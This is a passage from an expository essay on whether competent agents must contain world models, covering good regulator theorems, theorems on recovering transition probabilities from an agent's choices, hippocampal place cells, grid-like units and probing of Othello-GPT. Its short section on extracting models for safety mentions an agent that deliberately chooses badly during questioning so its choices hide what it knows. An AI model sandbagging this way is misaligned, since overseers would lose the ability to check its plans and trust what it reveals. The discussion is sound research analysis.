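Their title claimed this of every good regulator. According to *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), the mathematician John Baez in 2016 and the researcher John Wentworth in 2021 pointed out in blog posts that the proof covers only the simplest good regulators. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites Wentworth for a second criticism, that h may be constant. If a house is so well insulated that the lowest furnace setting keeps it at 20 °C in any weather, the best and simplest regulator ignores the weather. A constant h preserves no distinctions among the system's states. Low entropy is also not the same as success, since a house that is always at 5 °C has a perfectly predictable temperature.

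The theorem shows only that the simplest optimal regulators act deterministically. A lookup table can also act deterministically, and Richens and colleagues do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that, under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. For example, a linear controller that holds a room at exactly 20 °C despite an unknown but constant heat loss needs an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. Once the error is zero, the integrator's value stays constant, as the heat loss does. The principle requires the controller to match only the dynamics of the disturbance, and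 only for perfect control. The classical version also applies only to linear systems whose rules do not change over time, and extending it to nonlinear systems takes further assumptions.

Ruffini removes these restrictions by weakening the notion of a model. He measures the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A good regulator makes the record of outcomes simpler, as when a long list of indoor temperatures becomes "20 °C throughout". Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the description of the record. The information that the world W and the regulator R share is

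M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

which is the saving from describing them together. Many pairs of world and regulator could have produced the same record, and Ruffini gives more weight to pairs with short programs. He proves that each bit by which M falls short of Δ roughly halves the upper limit on a pair's weight. Successful regulation therefore makes shared information likely, given his preference for short programs. But shared information does not have to take the form of a copy, and the theorem does not indicate which relations in the world the regulator preserves.

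### Robots and vehicles without models

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles whose simple wiring produces apparently purposeful behaviour. One has two light sensors at the front, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away instead. Nothing in either vehicle records where the lamp is. The sensors indicate only how much light reaches them, and the vehicle's steering results from those signals, its wiring, the geometry of its body and the way the light spreads.

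In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a general case for such designs, arguing that the world is its own best model because a robot can look again instead of consulting a description. If someone moves a chair, a stored map may be wrong, but a robot that keeps sensing the room will register the change. Brooks built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each linking sensing to action without a central map.

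These machines act reliably only while the cues they need are available. If a wall hides the lamp, Braitenberg's vehicle has nothing to steer by, and a glass barrier in front of the lamp would stop the vehicle because it can't plan a detour. Brooks's position has nonetheless lasted. Richens and colleagues say that "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without an explicit model of their environment, have largely borne it out by generalising across a wide range of tasks. They add that such agents may have learned implicit models that nobody designed, so an agent's lack of an explicit model doesn't show that it has no model at all.

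### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that seem to have no model. They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that run in discrete steps. The agent's state x determines an action r(x). The environment, in state y, then moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading s. The agent then moves to state u(x, s).

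A thermostat is a simple example. Suppose a room warms by 1 °C each minute when its furnace is on and cools by 1 °C each minute when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 °C or below, "warm" at 24 °C or above, and "neither" in between. The thermostat has two states, on and off. A "cold" reading switches it on, a "warm" reading switches it off, and a "neither" reading leaves it unchanged.

An observer specifies the thermostat's goal by choosing a "good set" of acceptable situations, here those with a temperature from 19 to 25 °C. The thermostat is a good regulator if there is a "regulating set", a non-empty collection of situations within the good set that the thermostat and room never leave once they are in it. If the thermostat starts on at 20 °C, the room warms to 24 °C, cools to 20 °C and repeats the cycle. This gives a regulating set R that pairs "on" with 20 to 23 °C and "off" with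 21 to 24 °C.

The observer can now assign a belief to each state of the thermostat, namely the set of temperatures that accompany it in R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

In the on state, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 20 to 23 °C. Its beliefs change as a reasonable person's might. Someone who knew the room was in that range and then heated it for a minute would expect 21 to 24 °C, and a warm reading would narrow that to 24 °C. The thermostat switches off on that reading, and its new belief is 21 to 24 °C, which is less precise but still includes 24 °C. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget as long as it never rules out a temperature that is still possible.

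According to their theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can in this way assign it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. At least one of the agent's states must also have a non-empty belief. The theorem does not assume that the regulator is simple or that it observes everything.

The theorem is this general because it requires little of the agent's internal structure. The rule that a furnace warms the room by 1 °C a minute is in the observer's description, and nothing in the thermostat corresponds to it. The observer could also have chosen the largest regulating set, which would change the beliefs to 19 to 24 °C for "on" and 20 to 25 °C for "off" without changing the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation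 possible are real.

The model may also be trivial. If the thermostat jams in the off state but the climate keeps the room between 19 and 25 °C anyway, it still counts as a good regulator, with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast a doorstop, their example of a trivial case, with a detective whose knowledge changes with every clue. Braitenberg's vehicles fall in between. Since even a doorstop satisfies the theorem, the theorem doesn't contradict Brooks, and it doesn't support the claim that reliable action needs resemblance.

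### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues try to connect a world model to what an agent has learned about its actual environment. They use "world model" in a strong sense, to mean an approximation of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, and some sequence of actions can take it from any state to any other. The agent's goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions immediately, at the next step or eventually. An investigator can chain such goals into a sequence, whose length is the goal's depth, and can join sequences with "or", so that completing any one is enough.

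The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve such a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

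The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that roadworks on First Street sometimes turn the traveller back, so that a street walk from corner A reaches B with probability P and otherwise leaves the traveller at A. An investigator who doesn't know P asks an agent, now at corner C, to do one of two things:

- Begin with a street walk, then try the walk from A to B ten times in all, succeeding at most k times.
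- Begin with an avenue walk, then make the same ten attempts, succeeding more than k times.

The agent can always return to A for the next attempt, but it cannot influence how many attempts succeed. Its first move therefore reveals which result it treats as more likely. If P = 0.7, the chance of at most 6 successes is 0.35 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62. An optimal agent therefore starts with an avenue walk for every k from 0 to 6 and with a street walk when the investigator raises k to 7. The investigator divides 7 by the 10 attempts and gets an estimate of 0.7 without watching any of them.

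A less competent agent gives a less precise answer. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely option as long as that option is at least half as likely as the other. In this example it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the investigator's estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

### How accurate the recovered model must be

A goal with N attempts has depth n = 2N + 1, because each attempt involves going to the right corner and then getting a particular result, and the first move adds one more step. If k* is the value of k at which the agent switches, the investigator's estimate is P̂ = k*/N. Two results, "k* or more successes" and "k* or fewer", must each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or the agent would have broken its guarantee. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then limits the distance between k* and the expected number of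 successes. In terms of depth, the bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an optimal agent (δ = 0) and a transition with P = 0.5, goals of depth 51 give an error of at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001, since √(0.5/5000) = 0.01. If the goals are long enough, the bound is small even for an agent with a very high failure rate. At depth 5,001, an agent with δ = 0.99, which may achieve only 1% of the best possible success rate, still gives an error of at most 0.1.

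Richens and colleagues also state that when δ is small and n is large, the error scales as

O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

At δ = 0 this shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas the general bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The two are compatible because the general bound is an upper limit that holds for any failure rate below 1. It is loose for a good agent because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the average and spread of the number of successes. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average, so the error is at most 1/N. That is 0.04 at depth 51 and 0.0004 at depth 5,001, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 under the general bound. For small δ above zero, Richens and colleagues approximate the number of successes by a normal curve, which is accurate only if there are enough attempts for both successes and failures to be common.

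The theorem guarantees little about rare events. If P = 0.001, the error bound for an optimal agent at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent at this depth without distinguishing a rare event from an impossible one, and Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need only sparse models of common transitions. The theorem also assumes competence at goals involving every state. If no goal distinguished two states, an agent could treat them as one.

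### Immediate goals, and an experiment

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals must all be met at the next step needs no model. To reach B immediately, the traveller only needs to know which walk is more likely to get there. The choice is the same whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. If both walks were equally likely to reach B, either choice would be optimal whatever that probability was, so no procedure could estimate it from the agent's choices, even roughly.

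This result does not imply that Brooks's robots or Braitenberg's vehicles must model their environment, because they react to what they sense now and do not accept arbitrary sequences of goals. The same is true of a thermostat, since its one goal is fixed and an investigator can't offer it bets. The theorem therefore applies only to agents with a certain kind of flexibility, and an agent may be extremely reliable at one task without that flexibility.

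In an experiment, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, then used a simpler version of the procedure to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With 10,000 steps of training, the average error was 0.066 for goals of depth up to 10 and 0.031 for depths up to 600. With only 500 steps, the errors were 0.171 and 0.155, so deeper goals barely helped, presumably because the agents had poor information.

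Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked when average performance was good. Richens and colleagues had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from an agent's behavior. It doesn't test whether a model-free agent acquires one, though the theorem implies that it must if it is competent enough.

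### What the theorem leaves open about a network's insides

Suppose someone wrote a table that listed the best first move for every bet about every walk. The investigator's procedure would recover P from this table as well as from an agent that reasons about roadworks. The table contains the information, but no entry represents P, and nothing in the table computes with P. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example in planning.

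They argue that a capable agent's activations must encode the model, because its actions depend on its activations. However, the investigator combines the agent's answers to many goals, and a network computes a new activation for each one. A single activation may contain only enough information to settle a single bet, so the theorem does not establish whether a linear probe could read P from it. The theorem also sets no condition on distances between activations. A network might encode the corners of the block with four switches or with the two-number code, or spread the relevant information across its weights in a form that nobody recognises.

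In terms of the four grades, the theorem shows that information about the environment's dynamics can be recovered from the agent's behaviour over many goals. It does not show matching geometry, matching dynamics inside the agent, or exploitation.

The recovered model also may not be the one the agent uses. The procedure finds the true probabilities to within some error, and it can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly in planning. If we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. But this already assumes that the agent has a model.

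### Causal models and the risk of circularity

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps performing well under a large set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what causes what. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended this result to decisions that themselves affect the environment over time.

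The two theorems concern agents that need different knowledge. Suppose that a room's temperature and its thermometer reading change together in every state. An agent can pursue any goal in this room by knowing how its actions change the pair, without knowing which causes the other. If someone warms the thermometer with a hand, only an agent that knows the direction of causation can work out that the room is no warmer. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A claim about reliability therefore depends on whether the unfamiliar situations involve new goals or new environments.

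Richens and colleagues also use the 2024 theorem to raise a problem for intervention experiments. Researchers often conclude that a network has a world model if editing its activations changes its behaviour consistently, as though the world itself had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that requiring this consistency is close to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions, and by the 2024 theorem such an agent already has a causal model. Inferring a world model from this consistency therefore risks circularity.

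The warning is strongest where consistency is assumed. An experimenter can test consistency by replacing the network's code for one corner with its code for another and checking whether the network makes the correct move. But a few successful edits give evidence only about the states and relations they altered. Treating them as proof of a complete causal model would assume that untested edits would also work.

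### Extracting models for safety

Several proposals for AI safety depend on an accurate model of an agent and its environment, for instance to check a plan before the agent carries it out. But agents may become competent in environments that people cannot yet model. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a model of the environment from the agent itself. The guarantee on that model's accuracy improves as agents get better at long sequences of goals, which is also when Richens and colleagues expect unwanted strategies to become a more serious concern.

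The argument shows that extraction is possible in principle, but the procedure estimates each transition separately. Even the small experimental environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and Richens and colleagues call for methods that scale better. The guarantee also covers only agents that pursue the goals they are given. If an agent deliberately chose badly during questioning, its choices would not reveal the probabilities.

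### Randomness and partial observation

The theorem's assumptions that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the full state are especially unrealistic. Cifuentes (2026) removes both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that act at random, Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose its first move would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate on these bets, and the investigator would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the investigator looks for the point at which the agent starts to favour the other move. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 25 attempts, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 in the original theorem.

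He also shows that much simpler bets are enough. An agent can choose between one success, with probability P, and m failures in a row, with probability (1 − P)^m. If P = 0.2, an optimal deterministic agent prefers seven failures to one success, because 0.8⁷ is about 0.21, but prefers one success to eight failures, because 0.8⁸ is about 0.17. These two choices imply that P is between about 0.188 and 0.203.

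The result for partial observation is stranger, since it applies even to an agent that receives the same observation in every state. The bets have no time limit, so a blind traveller who wanders at random will eventually make all ten attempts at the walk from A to B. After the first move, wandering is as good as any other strategy. The agent only needs to judge which side of the bet is more likely to come true, and it may win without ever learning that it has won. Cifuentes points out that if goals concerned the agent's observations instead of the hidden states, an optimal agent might need no model of the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

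Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, approach partial observation differently, by assuming that the environment can return to its starting point. This lets an investigator recreate a history and query the agent repeatedly. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must then encode a predictive model of what it will observe. Such a model is closer to something the agent could check, but it describes observations and not necessarily the environment's underlying states.

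### What an agent must remember

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent must remember when it isn't told which of several hidden conditions it is in. Suppose two conditions require different actions at the same visible state. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in the two conditions when it reaches that state, because its action depends only on its memory and its goal.

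They also calculate how different the memories must be. Suppose that any nearly optimal agent is certain to reach the state, that a wrong action there reduces reward by 0.5, and that the agent earns 0.05 less than the best possible reward in each condition. If future rewards count in full, the agent takes a wrong action at most 0.05/0.5 = 10% of the time in each condition. The two distributions of memories must then differ by at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

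Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a grid with a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent's goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and in one of the two hidden conditions the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% it would have achieved by always committing to an arm, because it often dithered at the fork. An agent with a record of its last few steps reached 88%, and two recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step, reached 75% and 78%. When told the condition, an agent without memory always succeeded, but a recurrent network reached only 78%, so part of the recurrent networks' shortfall probably came from training and not from missing information.

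Linear probes supported the theorem's prediction about memory. When the agents first reached the fork, the probes did no better than chance at identifying which condition they were in. Once the agents had tried an arm and returned, the probes identified the condition with 97% to 100% accuracy in the agents with memory, but were still at chance in the agent without memory. A single on–off indicator for "swapped" would satisfy the theorem, however, so ForkWorld does not require a map. It does show that an agent may need information that its current view does not supply, which is a problem for Brooks's advice to look again.

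A second theorem gets closer to a model of the environment. It applies when an agent's memory is sufficient to predict how well each action would serve a range of additional goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next state. Some decoder can then recover approximate transition probabilities from the memory. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on one recurrent network's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next state. However, the theorem's assumption includes much of its conclusion, because a memory that predicts how well actions serve those goals already contains the predictions about the next state that the decoder recovers.

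## Maps in the rat hippocampus and in artificial navigators

The theorems about competent agents do not establish what form an agent's knowledge takes. Philosophers who think it takes the form of a map usually cite the rat hippocampus, a brain region crucial for navigation and memory. Neuroscientists can record from it while the rat navigates, and to some extent they can intervene in its activity. Some artificial networks contain units that behave like the rat's cells, and experimenters can inspect and silence these units much more easily.

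### Place cells and the nearness of places

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires most when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, so an experimenter who records many cells at once can work out where the animal is.

This map is in the activity of the place cells, not their anatomical arrangement. Poldrack (2020) points out in *The physics of representation* that place cells close to each other do not necessarily have fields close to each other. Williams describes the correspondence as a match between co-activation and nearness, in which cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other strongly and so tend to be active together.

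Part of this match is trivial, because two cells with overlapping fields both fire whenever the rat stands in the overlap, whatever the connections between them. Co-activation is more informative when the rat is asleep or standing still, because its movements then cannot explain the order in which the cells fire. *Is there a pilot in the brain?*, a review of how the brain keeps track of position, describes replay, in which cells that fired during an earlier experience fire again in order within about 50 to 100 milliseconds, and "preplay", in which sequences occur for places the animal has not yet visited.

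### How offline activity could select a route

Suppose a rat has learned the city block and has one place cell for each corner. Experience has strengthened the connections between the cells for neighbouring corners. First Street then closes between A and B, and the connection between their cells fades. The rat is at A and wants to reach B. While it stands still, its brain activates the cell for B. The activity reaches the cell for C after one step, D after two and A after three. Since the activity arrived at A from D, the rat goes to D, then C, then B. It needs no stored route for this trip, but it chooses correctly only if the connections among the cells match the open streets.

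Williams cites several models of route planning that use the correspondence between co-activation and nearness. Neuroscientists have measured the place fields and the sequences, but the models' account of how a sequence leads to a choice of route is a proposal about what a brain could do. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* notes that many models also assume that experience strengthens the connections between cells with adjacent fields. In an open arena, these connections alone might make activity spread outwards from the rat's position in a ring instead of along a single path.

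*Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* simulates place-cell sequences using a memory of the goal, stored in the connections from the cortex to the hippocampus. The sequences led to the goal by new routes across familiar ground, although the model stored no individual routes. The simulation shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that rats have it.

Even a rat that plans with its place cells need not exploit the match between co-activation and nearness. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguished three ways in which the rat might use them, which Shea (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses in a reply to critics:

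- The rat keeps a list of pairs of places between which it has moved, such as "A to B". Co-activation may have helped to compile the list, but the rat plans from the list.
- The rat calculates possible routes by running through chains of place cells, and uses the time that each transition takes as a measure of distance.
- Activity spreads through one large network that represents spatial relations across much of the environment at once.

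Shea accepts that only the second and third are structural representations and that only the third should be called a "cognitive map". He also concedes that much of the replay evidence he cited is consistent with the first.

### Recordings and disruptions

The best-known recordings linking replay to planning come from Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*. Earlier experiments had used tracks with few possible paths, so they could not distinguish planning a route from checking a few options. Pfeiffer and Foster used an open arena, where rats alternated between searching for food in unpredictable places and returning to a remembered one. They recorded up to 250 place cells at once, which let them decode the position the cells encoded in 20-millisecond windows. Before a rat set off for the remembered goal, its place cells fired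 in brief sequences that tended to trace a path from its position to the goal. These sequences predicted the path the rat took next, even for new combinations of start and goal.

The prediction was far from perfect. According to *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, some rats took a different path to the same endpoint, others followed the encoded path only part of the way, and a few took paths that never overlapped with it. The recordings are also correlational, so another part of the brain might choose the route while the hippocampus only reflects the choice.

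Representing the path ahead does not guarantee a correct choice either. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021), rats had to remember the location of a reward and return to it. Over successive trials, place cell sequences extended further ahead of the animal, but by about the same amount whether the rats then chose correctly or not. The study did find other differences between correct and error trials.

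Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the activity of place cells. In 2020, Robinson and colleagues used imaging to identify place cells that encoded important locations in a virtual environment, then activated selected cells with light. Activating a small number of them was enough to bias the animals' behaviour in a spatial memory task, which shows that place cells contribute to action. The experiment is similar to replacing a network's code for one corner with its code for another, and it also doesn't show whether the relations among the codes matter. An animal that used each place cell as an indicator and ignored those relations might respond in the same way. Ruling this out would require distorting the map itself, as in the experiment that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined.

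Disabling the hippocampus can also have surprisingly little effect. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can still take new routes to a fixed goal. Experiments with lesions, drugs and genetic changes support the region's importance in other tasks. But animals can navigate in several ways, including heading for a landmark and path integration, which means keeping track of position from their own movements. Flexible navigation alone therefore does not show that an animal is using a hippocampal map.

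Place cells might also guide action without planning over a map. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded them while rats crossed a honeycomb-shaped maze. The cells' firing depended on the rat's direction as well as its position, and the preferred directions across the population converged on the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal, the point of convergence moved towards it. A rat that followed this signal could head for the goal without working out how the places in between were connected.

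Shea agrees that there is not yet conclusive evidence that replay and preplay cause navigation. He mentions another possibility, the "successor representation", which records for each place how often an animal starting there can expect to visit every other place in the near future. It contains information about the layout, but the animal could use it without simulating a route. If a path closed, it would be wrong until the animal updated it.

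### Facchin's case against neural maps

Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that neuroscientists have never observed a structural representation in a brain, and that the usual candidates could not be one. He adopts Gładziejewski's four conditions for structural representation and requires a single physical thing to meet the first. Its parts must pair one-to-one with parts of the target, and one relation among its parts must stand for one relation in the target. A paper map meets this condition, but a map that showed some distances by spacing and others by colour would not.

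Like the visual cortex, the part of the cortex that deals with touch has a map-like layout, with cells arranged roughly like the parts of the body they serve. Facchin doubts that the brain makes use of this layout. He cites a 2016 experiment in which Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors around rats' heads to this region. The wiring matched the layout in some rats, so that the front sensor fed the area for the head, but not in others. All the rats eventually discriminated between infrared lights equally well, but those with matching wiring learned faster. A defender might count this as an effect of the resemblance, though Facchin is not persuaded. He also acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate the layout, because it changed which sensors fed which neurons.

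Place cells avoid this objection because their correspondence depends on which cells activate which, and changing that would change how the rat behaves. Facchin objects that place cells do not pair one-to-one with places, since they also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events. A map can still work if a few dots are ambiguous, such as one that stands for both Paris and Rome. But if nearly every dot had several meanings, nobody could say what the relation between two dots represented, so nobody could tell whether the map's accuracy explained its user's success.

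A defender of the hippocampal map might look for it in patterns of activity across a whole region, as researchers do with the activations of artificial networks. Facchin accepts that the set of all these patterns can match the structure of a domain. But a region can produce only one pattern at a time, so the patterns can't be parts of a single physical thing.

The two-number code for the city block fails this test, because only the codes for all four corners together match the layout, and the network never has all four at once. By Facchin's definition, the code is not a structural representation, even in the network that subtracts position from destination.

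Defenders can reply that the definition is too narrow. Shea's definition requires only a collection of representations in which a relation among the states represents a relation among the things they stand for. Facchin answers that states from different times form an abstract set, whereas a mechanism has only concrete parts. But a system can use relations among its states without using the whole set at once. The subtracting network has the codes for position and destination at the same time, and in the route-planning models each pattern of activity causes the next. Facchin's own distinction between structural maps and structural spaces suggests that much of the disagreement is about which structures to call structural representations, but defenders still need evidence that the brain depends on the structural match.

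Poldrack argues that any system that behaves adaptively must contain states with systematic causal, informational and structural relationships to the world, because it could not memorise a response to every possible input. A greyscale photograph of his cat, for example, has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are far more possible images of that size than atoms in the universe. This argument rules out a giant lookup table, but not a compact rule or a set of indicators.

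### Grid-like units in networks that track position

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which is closely connected to the hippocampus. Each fires at many locations, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The pattern looks like a coordinate system, and many neuroscientists have suggested that animals use it for path integration.

In 2018, Banino and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a recurrent network to perform path integration. At each step of a simulated rat's journey, the network received the rat's speed and rate of turning. It had to predict the activity of simulated place cells and of head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a particular way. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, although nobody had built these in. The result suggested that grids might be a natural solution to the task.

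Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this interpretation in 2022, after training thousands of networks with different designs. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended on details of the simulated place cells that the networks had to predict, such as the shape and width of their fields. Networks trained to output plain coordinates tracked position without developing grids.

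These experiments did not settle what grid cells are for. Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), in *NeuroAI*, ask whether path integration is the problem that grid cells solve. Dorrell and Whittington, in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review theories that try to identify a problem for which a grid pattern would be the best solution.

Banino and colleagues also built their network into an agent that searched for goals in virtual environments and stored the activity of the grid layer when it reached one. When they replaced the stored activity with the activity for another location, the agent went to that location and circled it. Silencing the most grid-like units also harmed its performance more than silencing an equal number of other units. So this agent probably relied on its grid-like units. The later results are compatible with that, because one system can depend on a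 structure that another, equally competent system lacks.

### Place-like units in networks that recognise objects

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial cells in networks that do not navigate. They placed a virtual agent in a three-dimensional laboratory and collected images from 289 positions, facing 24 directions at each. They fed these 6,936 images to several networks designed to recognise objects in photographs. Some of the networks were trained, and others had random weights.

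Linear probes could predict the agent's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall. When Luo and colleagues trained the probes on 30% of the positions and tested them on others, the errors were far smaller than those of guesses made without the images, even for the untrained networks. Many units also met criteria that neuroscientists use to identify place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, which fire near the edges of an enclosure. Most of these units fitted more than one category.

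Luo and colleagues had expected position to be decodable because an observer sees similar images from nearby positions. A network often turns similar images into similar activations, so its activation space can resemble the room even if the network has never learned anything about rooms.

Luo and colleagues next ranked the units by how closely each resembled a place cell, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained a new probe on the rest. The error in decoding position barely changed, even when they removed a large proportion of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original probe raised the error more, but position was still decodable. Because they trained a new probe after each removal, the experiment measures how widely the network spreads information about position. A process with fixed connections to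 the units most like place cells might still fail without them.

Reviewers for the journal *eLife* thought the paper's conclusions about the brain were too strong. They pointed out that the units' preferences for particular places were weaker than those of real place cells and usually also depended on heading. Rodents' spatial cells keep working in the dark, when a vision network would have no visual input. One reviewer also complained that the paper left out experiments that had manipulated place cells directly, including Robinson's.

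Luo and colleagues replied that they had not proposed a model of the brain. They regard their networks as null models, which show how much apparent spatial tuning can arise in a system with no spatial purpose. They ask that anyone who claims a special role for a type of cell first rule out this kind of explanation. That demand is reasonable and applies equally to artificial networks, where finding units that look like a map does not show that the map guides action. But the null models do not undermine the evidence from stimulating place cells or from editing the goal code in Banino's agent, since neither depends on what the units look like. The same reviewer suggested having the network navigate and then disabling its spatially tuned units. Luo and colleagues could not have run that test on their existing networks, which only processed images and did not choose movements.

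## The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can run that kind of test on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Because its output is a move, they can edit its internal representation of the board and check whether its moves change to match. They know the rules exactly, so they can calculate the correct board at any point and the legal moves after any edit.

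### Why a legal move depends on the history of the game

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. A move is legal only if the new disc traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The line can run along a row, a column or a diagonal. The trapped discs then change colour.

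A disc can therefore change colour several times without anyone playing on its square again. Suppose black opens at C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. If white replies at C6, this traps D5 between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. If white replies at E6 instead, E5 flips and D5 stays black. Black can play at D6 after the first reply but not after the second, because the move needs a white disc on D5 to trap against the black one on D4.

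The list of moves never includes D5. Whether D6 is a legal move depends on the colours of the discs along the lines through it, and those colours depend on earlier flips across the board.

### Training on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. The network has 8 layers and uses activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and it is trained to predict the next token. The input includes neither the rules nor a board, and nothing in it indicates that B4 is next to C4.

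Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 games from human championships. They tested both on games not in the training data. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game network and 5.17% of the time for the championship network, compared with 93.29% for an untrained one. To check whether the network had memorised its games, they removed every game that opened with C5, which is a quarter of all possible games, and trained again on 20 million of the others. The error rate was 0.02%.

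Li et al. next trained probes to predict from Othello-GPT's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25% of squares in the random network, so its accuracy on the trained network depended on what that network had learned, not just on the probe's own ability to compute the board.

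This is a world model in the weaker sense, meaning that it represents the states of the board but not necessarily how one state leads to the next.

### Editing the internal board

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activation x in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. In the example above, after the moves C5 and E6, an experimenter could change D5 from black to white. If the network uses its board to choose moves, D6 should become one of its predictions.

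Li and colleagues took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves this included and the legal moves it left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 when they did not edit its activations. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edits. The training data contained nothing close to these boards, so the network could not have learned which moves go with them from examples.

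Editing five layers in turn worked best, because after a single edit, later layers partly restored the original board using information that the edit had not changed. In their later paper on the meaning of "world model", Li and colleagues compare the activations to scratch paper on which some layers write parts of the board while others are already reading it.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares matter for a predicted move, by measuring how much changing each square lowered the move's probability. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

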